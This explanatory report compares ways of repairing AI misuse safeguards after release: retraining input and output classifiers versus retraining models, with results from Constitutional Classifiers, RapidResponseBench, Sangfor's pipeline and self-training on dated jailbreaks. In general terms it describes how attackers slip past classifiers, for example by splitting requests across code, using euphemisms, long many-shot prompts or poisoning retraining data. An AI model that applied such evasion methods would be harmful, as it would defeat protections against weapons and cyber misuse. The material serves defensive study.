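# Patching AI Safeguards After Deployment: Retraining Classifiers Versus Retraining Models

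## What a deployed safeguard consists of and what it means to update it

A misuse safeguard is any part of an AI system that keeps people from using it to do serious harm, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. Every safeguard built so far has holes. When someone finds a hole in a system already in public use, the developer can try to close it in two ways. It can retrain the classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. Or it can change the main model so that it declines the harmful request or lacks the knowledge to fulfil it. One argument for relying on classifiers is that retraining them is fast, while changing the main model is slow. Whether that is true depends on what the developer has to change.

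### Models, weights and versions

A large language model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly the nodes of a network affect one another. Training adjusts these numbers, and together they encode everything the model can do, including things its developer doesn't want it to do. The developer can't remove a capability by looking up an entry and deleting it, as in a database.

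Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, for example by fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. It needs much less computing power but a good deal of human labour. A model version is one finished set of weights that a developer releases under a name.

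Developers can keep training a model after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists continual fine-tuning among the ordinary ways to keep a released model up to date without repeating pretraining. So "changing the model" can mean anything from another round of fine-tuning to pretraining again from scratch.

The public normally uses a system built around a model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters. In a hosted system, the weights stay on the developer's servers and every request passes through any screening the developer has put there. Anyone can download an open-weight model, however, and run it without classifiers, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

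### The path of a request

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard design from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. If a user of a hosted system asks how to purify a certain chemical, an input classifier checks the prompt first. This classifier is a language model that Anthropic has fine-tuned only to tell restricted content from permitted content. A constitution, which is a list of rules in plain English, defines the two categories. The paper's example rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. Another AI model uses the rules to write many example prompts and answers, and the classifier learns from those.

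If the prompt passes, the main model starts to answer. At each token (a word or a piece of one), an output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, given the text so far. If the estimate goes over a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off, even mid-sentence.

The user of a system like this gets an answer, a refusal or a fallback, in which the system hands the flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with a fallback to the older Claude Opus 4.8 for certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model itself, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had switched the fallback on, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

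The two-classifier path is weak because each classifier checks only half of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited this. Some scattered fragments of a harmful question through a piece of computer code, where the input classifier missed it, and told the model to put the fragments together. Others had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which looks innocent without the prompt. Anthropic's researchers replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier that judges the answer together with the prompt. This classifier took more compute to run, so they put a less compute-intensive one in front of it and passed on only the traffic that the first one flagged, about a tenth of the total.

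In the latest version of the design, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity that the main model already produces as it works. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds roughly 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the first design. But a probe depends on the internal activity of one particular set of weights, so a developer that changes the model will probably have to retrain the probe too, or at least check that it still works.

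A classifier makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless request and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. Moving the classifier's threshold requires no training, but it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Developers of the most capable models have recently accepted many false positives on purpose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought misuse could be catastrophic and did not want to delay the model while it refined the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

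A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, and its severity depends on how much it unlocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks into minor ones, which unlock only requests that the company had blocked out of caution, narrow harmful ones, which unlock some specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because the attacker they have in mind is a novice who wants to carry out a long scientific process. Such a person needs detailed and correct answers to nearly every question along the way and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works on one question in ten is of little use.

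### Blocking access, removing knowledge, training refusals

A classifier controls access to a model's abilities without removing them. Claude Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to a small group of trusted users. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far above Opus 4.8 on tests of cyber skill, while Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers catch the requests and Opus 4.8 answers them instead. The same weights can therefore serve different users under different rules, but anyone who gets past the classifiers can use the full capability.

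Knowledge removal aims to leave the model with less hazardous knowledge for other safeguards to protect. One method is data filtering, in which the developer removes hazardous documents from the training data before the model learns from them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology that could be relevant to weapons and trained models from scratch on the remaining data. The models lacked the filtered knowledge but could still use such information when a prompt or search tool supplied it. Even a well-filtered model therefore still needs other safeguards.

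The other main form is unlearning, which starts from a finished model. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines its aim as eliminating the influence of particular training data or knowledge without retraining the model from scratch. It distinguishes methods that seek to remove the knowledge from methods that only suppress its effects on behaviour. The two can look alike from outside. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews the tests in use and finds that reported results depend on choices such as which attempts testers made to recover the knowledge. *DETER* (2026) tries a third, newer variant, which combines filtering with active suppression of the subject during pretraining.

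Refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests it could fulfil, fits neither description. It happens in post-training, often using human ratings of answers. In one version, adversarial training, developers write attacks and train the model to resist them. The result is stored in the weights, as with knowledge removal, but the model keeps the harmful knowledge, as it does behind a classifier, and the developer can redo the training without going back to pretraining. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an earlier update to the same international survey, groups refusal training with data filtering as "training safeguards" and puts classifiers among "deployment safeguards". This grouping is sensible as a guide to when the work happens, but misleading about the speed of repairs, because it puts the lightest change to the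 weights together with the heaviest.

Developers stack these layers in the hope that one will catch what another misses, an approach they call defence-in-depth. In the example above, the model itself might refuse the user's request, leaving the output classifier with nothing to block.

### The six steps of a repair

Whatever the developer decides to change, a repair runs through the same sequence.

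1. Notice. Someone has to find out that the hole exists. For Fable 5 in June 2026 it was researchers at Amazon, who got the model to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. A hole that nobody reports stays open however fast the developer can train, so the time an attacker has includes this step as well as the repair.
2. Assess. The developer works out how bad the hole is and where it lies. Anthropic tried the Amazon technique on weaker models, found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities, and classed the jailbreak as minor.
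3. Collect examples. One success is rarely enough to train on. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a classifier in commercial use for which one AI program writes matched pairs of harmful and harmless examples around each confirmed failure. A second program screens the batch and weights it towards cases that the current classifier gets wrong.
4. Train. The developer makes the change, usually starting from the safeguard it already has.
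5. Test. It checks that the hole is closed and that nothing else has broken. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and it also flagged more harmless coding requests than the old one. A US government testing centre examined both versions.
6. Release. The new version replaces the old one for users.

Every kind of update involves noticing a problem and assessing it, and most of the assessment is the same for all of them. Part of it is deciding whether any training is needed. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, one apparent universal jailbreak came from a fault in the surrounding software that retraining would not have fixed. The software kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it.

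From the third step on, the update processes differ, at first only slightly. A classifier needs examples labeled harmful or harmless. Refusal training needs much the same prompts, paired with the answers the model should give. These prompts are nearly useless for data filtering, because a jailbreak is a way of asking, and the developer must find the documents from which the model learned the answer. But if the knowledge really is absent, a new way of asking gets the attacker nothing, and the developer has nothing to fix. Knowledge removal needs updating when the filter missed something or when the developer changes its mind about what is hazardous.

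The safeguards differ most in the training an update requires. A classifier is a small model to retrain, and refusal training adds a round of post-training to an existing model. A change to the data filter affects only models trained on the newly filtered data, so a developer has to pretrain a model again. O'Brien and colleagues ran their whole filter in about a day and a half on 80 chips, using less than 1% of the computation that training took. Pretraining therefore accounts for nearly all of the computation needed to change a filter.

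New model weights need broader testing than a new classifier. Tests of a classifier check whether it blocks too much or too little, and how much delay and cost it adds. New weights can change any answer the system gives, including answers on subjects far from the repair. Bengio and colleagues cite models that were fine-tuned to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on very different topics. That fine-tuning was harmful and not a repair, but it shows that a narrow change can have wide effects. Releasing a new classifier is also a narrower change, because a developer can replace it without altering the model behind it.

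### The claim that classifiers are faster to update

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) write in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) is expensive and slow, so the safety training of deployed models is often "months or more behind the latest jailbreak attacks". They contrast this with using a separate classifier to detect jailbreaks, which a developer can update much more often than the model to keep up with new attacks.

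Piet and colleagues assert this but do not measure it. Their experiment tests a jailbreak detector against ten months of dated attacks, with the deployed model fixed and the defender able to change only the detector. That is a reasonable way to study detectors, but it leaves no repaired model to compare with the detector on speed or success.

The expense they cite also explains the delay better for some updates than for others. If "retraining" means repeating pretraining, it is clearly expensive. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of weights, and cites this as a reason to modify the finished model instead. An extra round of refusal training is a much smaller job, and its cost alone does not explain a lag of months. If deployed models do lag that far behind, some of the delay may come from testing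 and release, or from developers saving changes for the next version. Repairing a classifier also requires testing and release, and somebody has to notice the attack first.

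## Retraining a classifier from a few examples of an attack

When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer may have only one or two prompts that show how it works, but a classifier learns from thousands of examples. To repair the classifier quickly, the developer therefore needs to turn a few examples into many. Anthropic does something similar when it first builds a classifier from a constitution.

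### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic published its Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. Sharma and colleagues built one pair of them to block help with chemical weapons, using a constitution that lists harmful and harmless subjects. The harmful subjects include producing the most strictly controlled chemicals and evading export controls. The harmless list is much longer and includes cooking chemistry and soap-making, but also counterfeiting money and hacking into hospitals. These two crimes are listed as harmless because the classifiers are meant to block only help with chemical weapons, so they need examples of what to leave to other safeguards.

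A version of Claude that has not been trained to refuse writes requests on all these subjects, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software then augments the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. Anthropic also adds ordinary harmless prompts written by contractors.

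Both classifiers start out as language models that have been through pretraining only. Finished chatbots made worse starting points, probably because they had already learned broader ideas of what counts as harmful. The input classifier learns to read a prompt and predict the right verdict as the next word. The output classifier has a harder job, because it has to judge an unfinished answer. Suppose the answer has $T$ tokens and a label $y$, which is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If $p_t$ is the classifier's estimate after token $t$, training minimises

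$$L = \lambda L_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}(y, p_t)$$

BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. Summing it over all the tokens rewards the classifier for recognising a harmful answer early. The other term, $L_{\text{text}}$, is weighted by $\lambda$. It penalises mistakes in predicting the text itself and keeps the classifier from fitting its examples too narrowly. During training, the researchers gradually replace $p_t$ with the highest estimate so far, because a single estimate above the threshold is enough to cut off the answer when the classifier is in use.

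The last step is to set the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed blocking to rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Another applied to a test of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

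This step probably explains why the harmless half of the constitution was so useful. Adding examples generated from it improved the classifiers' jailbreak detection by over 40%, even though the training data already included harmless text. A classifier that gives many harmless prompts high scores needs a high threshold to let them through, and that threshold also lets some attacks through.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts without classifiers and 4.4% with them, according to Anthropic's announcement of the method. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with classifiers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

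### Where a new attack enters the pipeline

Most jailbreaks change how a request is presented but not its subject. The developer can handle such an attack in the augmentation step, by turning the new trick into another way of rewriting text, applying it to the existing examples, and retraining the classifier with the same constitution. The developer needs to rewrite the constitution only when attackers find a harmful subject that its rules don't cover, because that changes what the classifier is supposed to block.

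Some evidence suggests that augmentation is the right place to intervene. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally became more robust as they added more kinds of rewriting to the training data. They also tested the classifiers on attacks built from tricks held out of the training data, and the system blocked about 95% of them. So a classifier trained on many tricks catches some that it has never seen, but a newly reported jailbreak is by definition one that it missed.

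Examples of a new attack can also come from automated red teaming, in which a model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes similar attacks. Sharma and colleagues warn that poor examples can make a classifier worse, and they recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from a model without safeguards. They left out this kind of data when training their chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless prompts that came with it were too close to the restricted subjects.

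The same loop also reduced false positives in early experiments. The researchers looked at what the previous version had wrongly blocked, added those subjects to the harmless half of the constitution, and retrained the classifier.

Sharma and colleagues write that they could adapt their classifiers "quickly" when they noticed weaknesses during development, because nobody had to collect data by hand, but they give no figure. Anthropic didn't test this when it invited people to attack a demonstration system for a week in February 2025. It deliberately left the classifiers unchanged so that participants could look for weaknesses in a fixed system. The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants got detailed answers to all eight test questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. By its count, 339 people with at least some success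 had spent about 3,700 hours trying.

An automatic grader told the participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which is help a real attacker wouldn't have. Even so, the week gives a rough idea of how long a fixed classifier lasts against several hundred motivated people, though not of how much an update on the sixth day would have helped. Some of the same Anthropic researchers had studied that question on a small scale three months earlier.

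### The Rapid Response experiment

Jailbreak defences have a poor record, and people have broken several within hours of release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore suggest that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class after seeing a few examples, rather than aim for a defence that never fails. They built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to test whether this is feasible.

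The benchmark uses six attack strategies. In general terms, these are:

- an attacking model that keeps rewording a prompt until it works;
- a harmful request hidden inside an innocent-looking task;
- an instruction to add a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing;
- a very long prompt filled with examples of a model complying;
- a conversation that escalates step by step;
- a request written in code.

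Each strategy has an original version and an altered one, which might add misspellings, use a different innocent-looking task or switch to another code. Peng and colleagues ran every strategy on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests, one to produce training material, one to test the original version and one to test the altered version. A defence therefore can't do well by memorising the requests it has seen.

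The experiment used Llama-Guard-2-8B, an openly available classifier from Meta, to protect three models: GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The classifier read only the user's prompt. Developers have long since replaced all three models with stronger ones. The experiment assumes that the developer always discovers the attack, but only after sending a harmful answer. The test starts from that point.

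### Turning one example into a thousand

Peng and colleagues use a method they call proliferation, which serves the same purpose as the augmentation step and starts from a real attack. They showed a language model one successful jailbreak and asked it to describe the jailbreak's strategy, then to write a new prompt that used the same strategy to ask for something else. They repeated this 1,000 times for each strategy, across many kinds of harmful request.

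Some of the variants lost their intended meaning, but the method doesn't need every one to be good. A prompt meant to be about breaking into a computer network became a muddled question about secure access, and another, meant to be about explosives, became a question about building a neighbourhood warning device.

Peng and colleagues then compared five ways of using the examples:

- Regular expressions. A language model writes text patterns that match the attack, tests them against harmless prompts and revises them up to five times. The system blocks any prompt that matches one of the patterns.
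- Fine-tuning. The researchers train Llama Guard further on the 5,000 to 6,000 attack prompts and an equal number of harmless ones. They go through the data once and adjust only a small set of added weights.
- Embeddings. Another model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple statistical formula learns to separate attacks from harmless prompts.
- Few-shot examples. For each incoming prompt, the system finds the five most similar known attacks and shows them to Llama Guard along with the prompt. No training takes place.
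- A defensive prompt. A language model writes a short reminder to consider the request carefully, and the system attaches it to the user's prompt before the main model reads it.

Fine-tuning worked best. After the researchers had seen one example of each strategy, it reduced the success of the original attacks by an average of 99.6% (more than 240-fold) and that of the altered attacks by 93.6% (more than 15-fold).

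Regular expressions also did well on the original attacks, with a reduction of more than 15-fold from one example, but they and the embeddings lost much more of their effect when the attacks changed. Regular expressions lose effect because they look for particular wording, which an attacker can replace. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, similarly concludes that rule-based systems may fail against jailbreaks that depart from known patterns, while trained classifiers cope better with new ones. A developer might still use a regular expression as a stopgap while preparing a better update.

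Much of fine-tuning's lead came from the generated variants. Without them, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average, counting original and altered versions together, compared with about 1.3% with the maximum number of variants. The researchers repeated the one observed jailbreak until both training sets were the same size, so the improvement must have come from the variety of examples rather than the amount of data. Without variants, the defensive prompt did better than both fine-tuning and regular expressions, but it gained almost nothing when variants were added.

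Generating more variants helped more than using a better model to generate them. Peng and colleagues tried generating models with between 8 billion and 405 billion weights. Going from the weakest to the strongest cut the attacks that got past the fine-tuned classifier by about 40%, but the improvement wasn't steady from one model to the next. A developer in a hurry can therefore generate a thousand prompts with an ordinary model instead of waiting for a better one.

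### What happened to harmless prompts

A classifier can stop more attacks simply by refusing more prompts of every kind. To rule this out, Peng and colleagues adjusted the threshold after fine-tuning so that the system refused the same share of harmless prompts as before. Any fall in successful attacks then had to come from telling attacks and harmless prompts apart more accurately. They set the threshold on the training data and then measured refusals on WildChat conversations. All five methods raised refusals somewhat, but fine-tuning caused the smallest increase, which was minimal.

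That result makes the retrained classifier look somewhat better than it is. The original Llama Guard had probably not been trained on WildChat, as Peng and colleagues point out, while the retrained version had been trained on thousands of its prompts as examples of harmless text. The conversations had also been filtered to remove inappropriate content, so few were likely to be hard to classify.

Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general-knowledge exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. The increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on ordinary traffic therefore doesn't show how much a working chemist might be affected.

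An update can also easily make a classifier block harmless prompts that share the form of the attack. Many people, for example, ask a chatbot to play a role for innocent reasons. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* reports figures from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells a classifier to businesses. Before an update, the classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. In effect, it treated role-play as a sign of harm. After training on harmful and harmless role-play together, it caught 98% of the harmful prompts and blocked about 2% of the harmless ones.

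Peng and colleagues took their harmless examples from everyday conversations and also measured refusals on everyday conversations. Their benchmark would therefore barely show it if the update had taught the classifier to block a whole style of writing. Sangfor's matched pairs of harmful and harmless examples seem safer, because style alone doesn't reveal which example is harmful.

### Why the altered attacks matter more

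When a jailbreak stops working, the attacker will see the refusals straight away, and the obvious next step is to change the prompt a little and try again. The 240-fold reduction therefore applies mostly to prompts that attackers will soon stop sending. The 15-fold reduction is a better guide to how well the classifier will work once attackers change their prompts, though it is probably still too favourable.

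Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, without studying the updated classifier to find out what it still missed. A real attacker can send it one variation after another and keep whatever works. They acknowledge that people who know how the updates are made might design attacks around them, and leave this for further research.

The researchers' own experience suggests that a small adjustment can make a failed attack work. In its usual form, the attack with the very long prompt failed completely because Llama Guard recognised the harmful content. The researchers then modified the attack to influence the classifier as well as the main model, and it got through. They did this before any update, and the benchmark doesn't test whether an attacker could do the same to the updated system.

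The experiment also does not measure how long a response takes. "Rapid" refers to how few examples a defence needs, and Peng and colleagues report attack success against the number of examples seen. The training itself is a small job, a single pass over roughly 10,000 to 12,000 prompts with a modest classifier. But a developer also has to discover the attack, test the new version and release it, and the experiment covers none of these steps. Peng and colleagues say that a fast response would need efficient procedures for all three, and that it would suit some kinds of misuse better than others.

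The result is therefore narrower than the study's title suggests. It shows that in 2024 one example of an attack contained enough information to train a classifier that was much better against that attack and modest variations of it. It does not show how long such a repair takes in practice or how long it holds once attackers respond.

### Updating without retraining

Classifiers have continued to struggle with unfamiliar attacks since 2024. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested an 8-billion-weight version of Llama Guard and found that it blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts but did much worse on jailbreaks that were absent from its training. Several later projects try to make the update even lighter by leaving all the weights unchanged.

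Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, keep a library of harmful requests, each paired with a safe answer. The system finds the entries most similar to each incoming prompt, usually four, and places them before the prompt as examples of how the main model should respond. Developers can patch a vulnerability by adding entries to the library, which started with 50,000 ordinary harmful requests. For two of the three attacks they studied, 8 to 16 new entries were enough for the search to find the right kind of example nearly every time.

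The main test used 100 added entries for each attack, with material taken partly from RapidResponseBench. The table gives the average attack success rate over three small open-weight models.

| Attack, in general terms | No defence | With retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Request translated into a less common language | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Request hidden in an innocent-looking task | 58.3% | 9.7% |
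| Instruction to warn instead of refusing | 53.4% | 20.4% |

Individual results varied considerably from the averages. Against the third attack, one of the three models still gave harmful answers almost a third of the time. The test prompts also used the same form of attack as the entries in the library, so the results are comparable to those from Peng and colleagues' easier test, not the one with altered attacks.

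Chen and colleagues present retrieval as a way to avoid repeatedly fine-tuning the protected model. They mistakenly attribute that approach to Peng and colleagues, who fine-tuned only the classifier. Chen and colleagues compared retrieval only with two defences that use fixed prompts, so their experiments don't show whether it beats a retrained classifier. The closest evidence is in the 2024 study, where Llama Guard did worse when shown examples than when trained on them.

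Retrieval also moves some of the computing work from the update to everyday use. Chen and colleagues found that the search needed an additional 29 gigabytes of graphics memory and increased the time to run a standard set of test questions from 49 to 81 seconds. They call this manageable, and it may be for a small service. But a company that answers millions of prompts a day would have to run the search on every one, including the vast majority that have nothing to do with the attack.

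*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that checks both prompts and answers. It builds its own knowledge base about attacks and refines it from feedback. In tests with more than ten families of jailbreak and three protected models, it detected 93.9% of attacks. That is an overall detection rate, so it can't be compared directly with the before-and-after figures from RapidResponseBench.

### Retraining in under a day

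Sangfor has used a system based on the retraining approach since April 2026. All the figures for it come from researchers at Sangfor and their academic partners. For each new jailbreak, staff collect at least 30 examples and write a description of the technique. A language model then works out rules for rewriting any request in the style of the jailbreak, and a program applies those rules to requests that Sangfor has already labelled as harmful or harmless.

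One round takes about 16 hours. Staff spend about 2 hours confirming the attack and preparing the examples. Generating about 4,000 training samples takes 5 hours, checking and selecting them takes 3, and training the classifier takes 6 on eight high-end chips. If the new version falls slightly short, a further training stage adds about 8 hours. The same job used to take Sangfor's staff 40 to 90 hours by hand.

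Training thus takes less than half the time in even this short process, and making and checking the examples takes longer. The total excludes the release review and any time before staff begin to confirm the threat. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, the pace of updates now depends partly on that review and partly on how quickly new threats appear.

In its first two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which little training text exists. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, so the training data was poor, and after two failed attempts the company's staff took over. Any method that has AI models generate variants of an attack shares this weakness, because the models have to be good at the thing the attacker is exploiting. The system also handles only single prompts and single exchanges, so it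 wouldn't help with attacks that unfold over a long conversation.

The researchers did check whether the updates worked beyond Sangfor's own traffic. For three of the jailbreak types, they reproduced attacks from published papers that they hadn't used in training. The final classifier scored between 92 and 97 out of 100 on these attacks by F1, a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. This is encouraging, but the published attacks existed before the classifier did, so they too are weak evidence of how the updated version would perform against someone who sets out to beat it.

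Starting the update automatically is harder than running it. *AdaptiveGuard* retrains its classifier when a prompt looks unlike its previous data. The Sangfor study compared *AdaptiveGuard* with Sangfor's own classifier on three jailbreak techniques and three newly harmful subjects. *AdaptiveGuard* never started an update for two of the subjects, because the prompts were written in ordinary language. It scored 19 out of 100 on misinformation about territorial claims, against 99 for Sangfor's classifier. On the threats it detected, *AdaptiveGuard* sometimes updated faster than Sangfor's classifier but was always less accurate.

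Sangfor's staff, by contrast, decide when a round begins. They learn of new attacks from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums, and a program also flags groups of at least 30 unusual conversations for them. Involving staff takes time, but the company does it partly for security. *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that attackers who get their own material into the examples can corrupt a classifier retrained this way, although a generating model hardened against such manipulation prevented the damage in the case tested.

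## Keeping a classifier current as attacks change

Sangfor faced 15 new threats in two months, or about one every four days. A developer that runs a classifier for a year will therefore have to repair it repeatedly. How much work that takes depends on how fast attacks change and how much of the updating can be automated.

Researchers use the term distribution shift when the data a system receives in use differs from the data it was trained on. A classifier trained on last month's jailbreaks receives a different mix this month, because people invent new ones, share those that work and drop those that don't. The correct label for any given prompt stays the same, but more and more prompts are of kinds the classifier wasn't trained on. Harmless prompts change too, as people find new uses for chatbots.

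### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

Researchers need dated attacks to measure the shift. Piet and colleagues built a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat. Privacy rules kept the researchers from using developers' own traffic, so they reconstructed the attacks from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreaks.

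The researchers drew ten jailbreaks at random for each day, giving 3,000. Half of the draws favoured prompts with the most votes, which a novice would find first, and half favoured prompts gaining votes fastest, which an experienced user might follow. The other 900 jailbreaks come from a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar sites, described in *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Nearly all are universal jailbreaks, written as reusable wrappers, and the researchers put a different harmful request into almost every one.

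They then fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on the first month of data and did not retrain it. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. That is a large relative increase, but the classifier still caught more than 94% of attacks.

The classifier may well decay faster in practice. The 3,000 jailbreaks from the website use only 74 different wrappers, so the same ones reach the classifier many times. Piet and colleagues also date each wrapper from the day its vote count peaked, so their data leaves out the early period when only a few people know about a jailbreak, which is when a developer would want to catch it.

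### Letting the classifier label its own training data

The obvious remedy is to have people label each week's prompts and retrain the classifier on them. This is too expensive for a service with heavy traffic. Piet and colleagues tried self-training instead, which needs people only at the beginning:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the developer trains a classifier on them.
2. During the next week, the classifier labels every new prompt as a jailbreak or harmless.
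3. The developer adds these prompts to the training set and treats the labels as correct.
4. The developer trains a new classifier on everything collected so far. It labels the following week's prompts, and the cycle repeats.

Over the whole period, self-training cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining each week on perfect human labels gave the same 0.3%.

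A classifier can improve by training on its own labels because most new jailbreaks resemble older ones. The classifier is less confident about the new ones but usually still labels them correctly, and training on them makes it more confident, so it can recognise the next variation as well. But this method can't correct the classifier's mistakes, because a jailbreak it misses goes into the training set labelled as harmless, and the next version learns that label.

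The quality of the first labels therefore matters a great deal. With a full month of human labels at the start, retraining monthly worked as well as retraining weekly. Both schedules missed 0.3% of jailbreaks in the last month of data, compared with 5.5% for a classifier that was never retrained. The schedule did matter when there was only a week of human labels at the start. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed in that case, at a false positive rate of 0.3%. A classifier that was never retrained missed 4.5%.

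| Labels used in retraining | Weekly | Monthly | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| From people | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| From the classifier itself | 2.7% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

After a poor start, retraining the classifier every two months on its own labels did not help. At a looser false positive rate of 1%, even weekly self-training did slightly worse than no retraining.

Two attempts to save money on retraining left the classifier missing more jailbreaks than before. In the first, Piet and colleagues retrained it on only the half of the prompts it was least sure about. At a false positive rate of 1%, it then missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 2.0% without retraining and 0.2% after retraining on all the data. The uncertain prompts are the most likely to have wrong labels, and the easy ones seem to keep the classifier stable. The second attempt used a cheaper design that retrained only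 a final layer on a frozen model. Self-training raised its misses from 3.6% to 4.4%, although human labels would have cut them to 0.1%.

In 2023, a developer with good initial data could keep up with publicly shared jailbreaks by retraining the classifier monthly. But Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the classifier or don't try to get around it, and they leave out attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. The slow change in jailbreaks reflected the habits of the people who posted them that year. An attacker who knew that the classifier was retrained on its own labels could deliberately send prompts that it would wrongly label harmless.

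### Attacks unlike anything in the training data

Self-training depends on gradual change, so Piet and colleagues also tested the classifier on two kinds of attack that were absent from their data, GCG and AutoDAN. Both use a computer search to find text that makes a model comply with a harmful request, and that text can look nothing like human writing. Of the attacks that drew a harmful answer, the classifier caught only 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN. The researchers didn't retrain the classifier on its own labels for these prompts, but most of those labels would have been wrong.

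For such cases they propose active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does rather than what it looks like. A universal jailbreak should work on many different harmful requests, so the system tries a suspected one on other harmful requests.

The system first uses an OpenAI moderation tool to check whether the main model's answer was harmful, and drops every prompt whose answer was not, because the remaining steps are too expensive to run on all traffic. Next, a language model separates the suspected wrapper from the request inside it, which it did successfully in 95% of cases in a separate test. The system then puts ten other harmful requests into the wrapper, each involving a different type of harm, and sends them to a small model that normally refuses all ten. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

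The system counts the types of harm a prompt produces, rather than the number of harmful answers, because some prompts produce the same harmful answer whatever request is inserted. A long violent story might produce ten violent answers, but it would score only one out of ten because those answers show only that the story is violent.

Active monitoring caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks. Most of its failures came from the separation step, which worked poorly when part of the prompt was nonsense. Active monitoring did worse than the retrained classifier on the ordinary jailbreaks from 2023, as this comparison at a false positive rate of 1% shows.

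| Method | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, a ready-made classifier from Meta | 13.1% |
| Active monitoring | 4.1% |
| Classifier trained once, on the first month | 2.0% |
| Classifier retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% |

The comparison makes active monitoring look better than it is, because the 4.1% miss rate counts only jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer. Active monitoring missed 18.5% of all attempts. Piet and colleagues argue that failed attempts matter less because the main model resisted them, and that an effective jailbreak will become apparent when someone reuses it. PromptGuard was at a disadvantage because the other classifiers had been trained on the same collection of jailbreaks. It can also read only 512 tokens at a time, so the researchers had to split longer prompts.

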